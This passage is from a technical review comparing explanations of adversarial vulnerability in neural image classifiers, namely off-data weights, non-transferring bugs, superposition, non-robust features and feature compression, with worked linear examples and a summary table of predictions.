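The theory allows only perturbations of order √(d/N), much shorter than the usual order of √d. It also describes training at convergence, where the initial off-data weights no longer matter. It therefore proves that perturbations can contain real evidence, but it cannot determine how much of a perturbation comes from leftover off-data weights in a network whose training stops earlier.

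### Perturbations that fool only one network

Perturbations that exploit learned features should transfer between networks better than those that exploit off-data weights, which training leaves at their initial values. If two linear models have independent random starts and 752 off-data directions, the cosine between their off-data weights is typically only about 0.04, so an off-data perturbation for one should hardly affect the other. Networks trained on the same data tend to learn similar features, so perturbations that change those features should often cause errors in both.

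Crawford and colleagues attacked one network and tested the altered images on four others that differed only in their random initialization. They call an adversarial example a "bug" if the other networks' outputs hardly change. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of successful weak attacks produced bugs, while stronger attacks mostly changed features the other networks also used. Adversarial training protected against bugs at small perturbation sizes.

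Perturbations designed not to transfer were also easy to disrupt. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, the network gave the original label again for about 86% of them, while ordinary adversarial examples kept their new label 95% of the time.

Initial weights that training leaves unchanged would produce bugs, but the study did not measure whether the bugs lie in off-data or low-variance directions. The networks were convolutional, so they may have had no such weights.

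### Superposition

Another possible explanation for adversarial vulnerability is superposition. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. In superposition, a layer with n neurons stores more than n features, so their directions cannot all be orthogonal. This can work if few features are active at once, but activating one still slightly changes the apparent strength of others, and an attacker can add up many of these small changes.

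Suppose a network classifies inputs by which of four numbers is largest, but has only two hidden values, x₁ − x₃ and x₂ − x₄. It uses these as the scores for classes 1 and 2, and their negatives for classes 3 and 4. For the input (1, 0.5, 0, 0), class 1 has the highest score, 1, and class 2 is next with 0.5. Raising x₃ to 0.6 lowers the class 1 score to 0.4, so the network predicts class 2, although x₁ is still the largest number. All four inputs can vary in the data, so this weakness does not need an off-data direction.

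Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability in small models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden values and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the training data increased superposition and generally made the models easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one comparison the ordinary model had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

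The experiments on real images used ResNet-18 classifiers and sparse autoencoders, which are trained to approximate a layer's activations using a few features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately than those of non-robust networks. In the last stage of one network, the average number of active features rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under a multi-step attack, but only to 128 under a one-step attack.

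Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in the image networks, so these results do not show that superposition made the networks fragile. A robust network may ignore fine detail for other reasons and therefore have fewer features to store.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test on a task like the example above. For a two-layer linear network, the overlaps between the class directions determine the best attack. Attacks found by gradient descent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this predicted attack. When the hidden layer had as many values as classes, 1000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

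They then trained vision transformers, another kind of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the output. On CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the other classes' scores, with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two values but only 0.16 when it had ten, one per class. Some attacks still succeeded with ten values, so overlap cannot be the main reason they worked.

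In a network without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay raised the same correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 by reducing the number of dimensions the network used. Stevinson and colleagues warn that regularisation may therefore create vulnerabilities. However, the correlation describes the pattern of successful attacks and doesn't measure how large a perturbation they need. Weight decay could increase interference while also shrinking off-data weights.

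### Feature compression

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, argue that networks are fragile because they base decisions on a small part of the available evidence. Their simplest linear example with two classes has inputs

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_d a_d,

where each zⱼ is +1 or −1, the aⱼ are fixed random Gaussian vectors, and the label is z_d. There are 2^d possible inputs.

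Suppose that a linear classifier outputs the label exactly on all of them. Changing any other zⱼ must leave the output unchanged, so w·aⱼ = 0 for every j below d, and w·a_d = 1. Only one direction is orthogonal to the first d − 1 vectors. Let q be the unit vector along it, with its sign chosen so that r = q·a_d is positive. Then

w = q/r,

and every input is at distance r from the boundary. This distance is the absolute value of a single standard Gaussian number, typically about 0.7 whatever the dimension. The distance between the classes is at least a constant times √d, so a nearest-neighbour classifier that knows all 2^d points withstands perturbations of order √d.

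A two-dimensional example shows the difference. With a₁ = (3, 0) and a₂ = (2, 0.5), the positive points are (5, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5), and the negative points are (1, −0.5) and (−5, −0.5). The linear classifier has weights (0, 2), so it uses only the vertical coordinate, and a vertical move of 0.5 reaches its boundary. The closest points of opposite classes are 2.24 apart, so a nearest-neighbour classifier withstands any perturbation shorter than 1.12. No straight line can do better than 0.5, because the segments that join the two points of each class are only 1 apart. The weakness therefore comes from the straight boundary, not from poor training.

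The vertical direction has low variance but isn't off-data. The data's standard deviation is 0.5 vertically and 3.6 horizontally, and the vertical coordinate predicts the label perfectly. In d dimensions, the variance along q is r², while the average variance per direction is about d. So the attacked direction is what Ilyas and colleagues call a useful, non-robust feature. Gao and colleagues, however, regard it as part of a larger robust feature, here the whole vector a_d, and argue against removing it from the data.

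The theorem for nonlinear networks applies near a single input, where each class score is almost linear. It compares a small step from one class towards another with the shortest perturbation that changes both class scores by the same amounts as the step. This perturbation is at most as long as the part of the step that lies in the plane of the two scores' gradients. If the gradients and the step have random directions, that part is shorter than the whole step by a factor of about √(d/2), where d is the input dimension, or 39 for CIFAR-10. But training could align the gradients with the real differences between classes, and the theorem does not determine how far it does.

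Off-data weights can make compression worse, because they bring the boundary closer without adding any evidence.

### What would remain without off-data weights

A direct test would be to delete a trained network's off-data weights, or project every input onto P, and then repeat the attacks. The other accounts all predict that adversarial examples would remain.

| Account | Prediction without off-data weights | Evidence so far |
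|---|---|---|
| Errors on the manifold (Gilmer and colleagues) | On-manifold errors stay where they are | The spheres have no off-data directions, and attacks still succeed |
| Non-robust features (Ilyas and colleagues) | Perturbations still change real evidence, and a network can still learn from them | Kumano and colleagues' proof uses perturbations inside P; no direct test on images reported |
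| Superposition (Gorton and Lewis; Stevinson and colleagues) | Interference between features remains | The small models have no off-data directions; no direct test on image networks reported |
| Feature compression (Gao and colleagues) | The few directions in use remain easy to attack | The data in the linear example have no off-data directions; no direct test on image networks reported |

The closest tests on images also suggest causes other than off-data directions. When Melamed and colleagues shrank the starting weights on projected MNIST images, the distance to the boundary within P hardly changed, and Carlini and Wagner still fooled networks whose inputs were first projected with PCA. In unprojected CIFAR-10 images, even the last principal components have some variance, so there is little strictly off-data weight to remove. Such weights therefore cannot be the main reason CIFAR-10 networks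 are fragile.

The accounts conflict more directly over low-variance directions. A large weight there may be left over from the random start, or the network may have learned it because the direction helps to predict the label. If the weight is left over, the perturbation should rarely transfer to other networks, and a network trained on it should learn nothing useful. A perturbation based on a learned weight should transfer, and a network trained on it should learn something useful. One network can have both kinds of weight, and Crawford and colleagues' results suggest that the mix depends on the size of the attack.

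Superposition can also add to off-data sensitivity. Interference in later layers could make the output more sensitive to the first-layer neurons and, through the frozen first-layer weights, to off-data directions.

The accounts disagree about what adversarial training changes. Ilyas and colleagues hold that it makes a network rely on different features, while Shamir and colleagues hold that the decision boundary stays similar and only its dimples get deeper. Comparing the outputs of a standard network and an adversarially trained one on clean images that lack one kind of feature could help decide between them.
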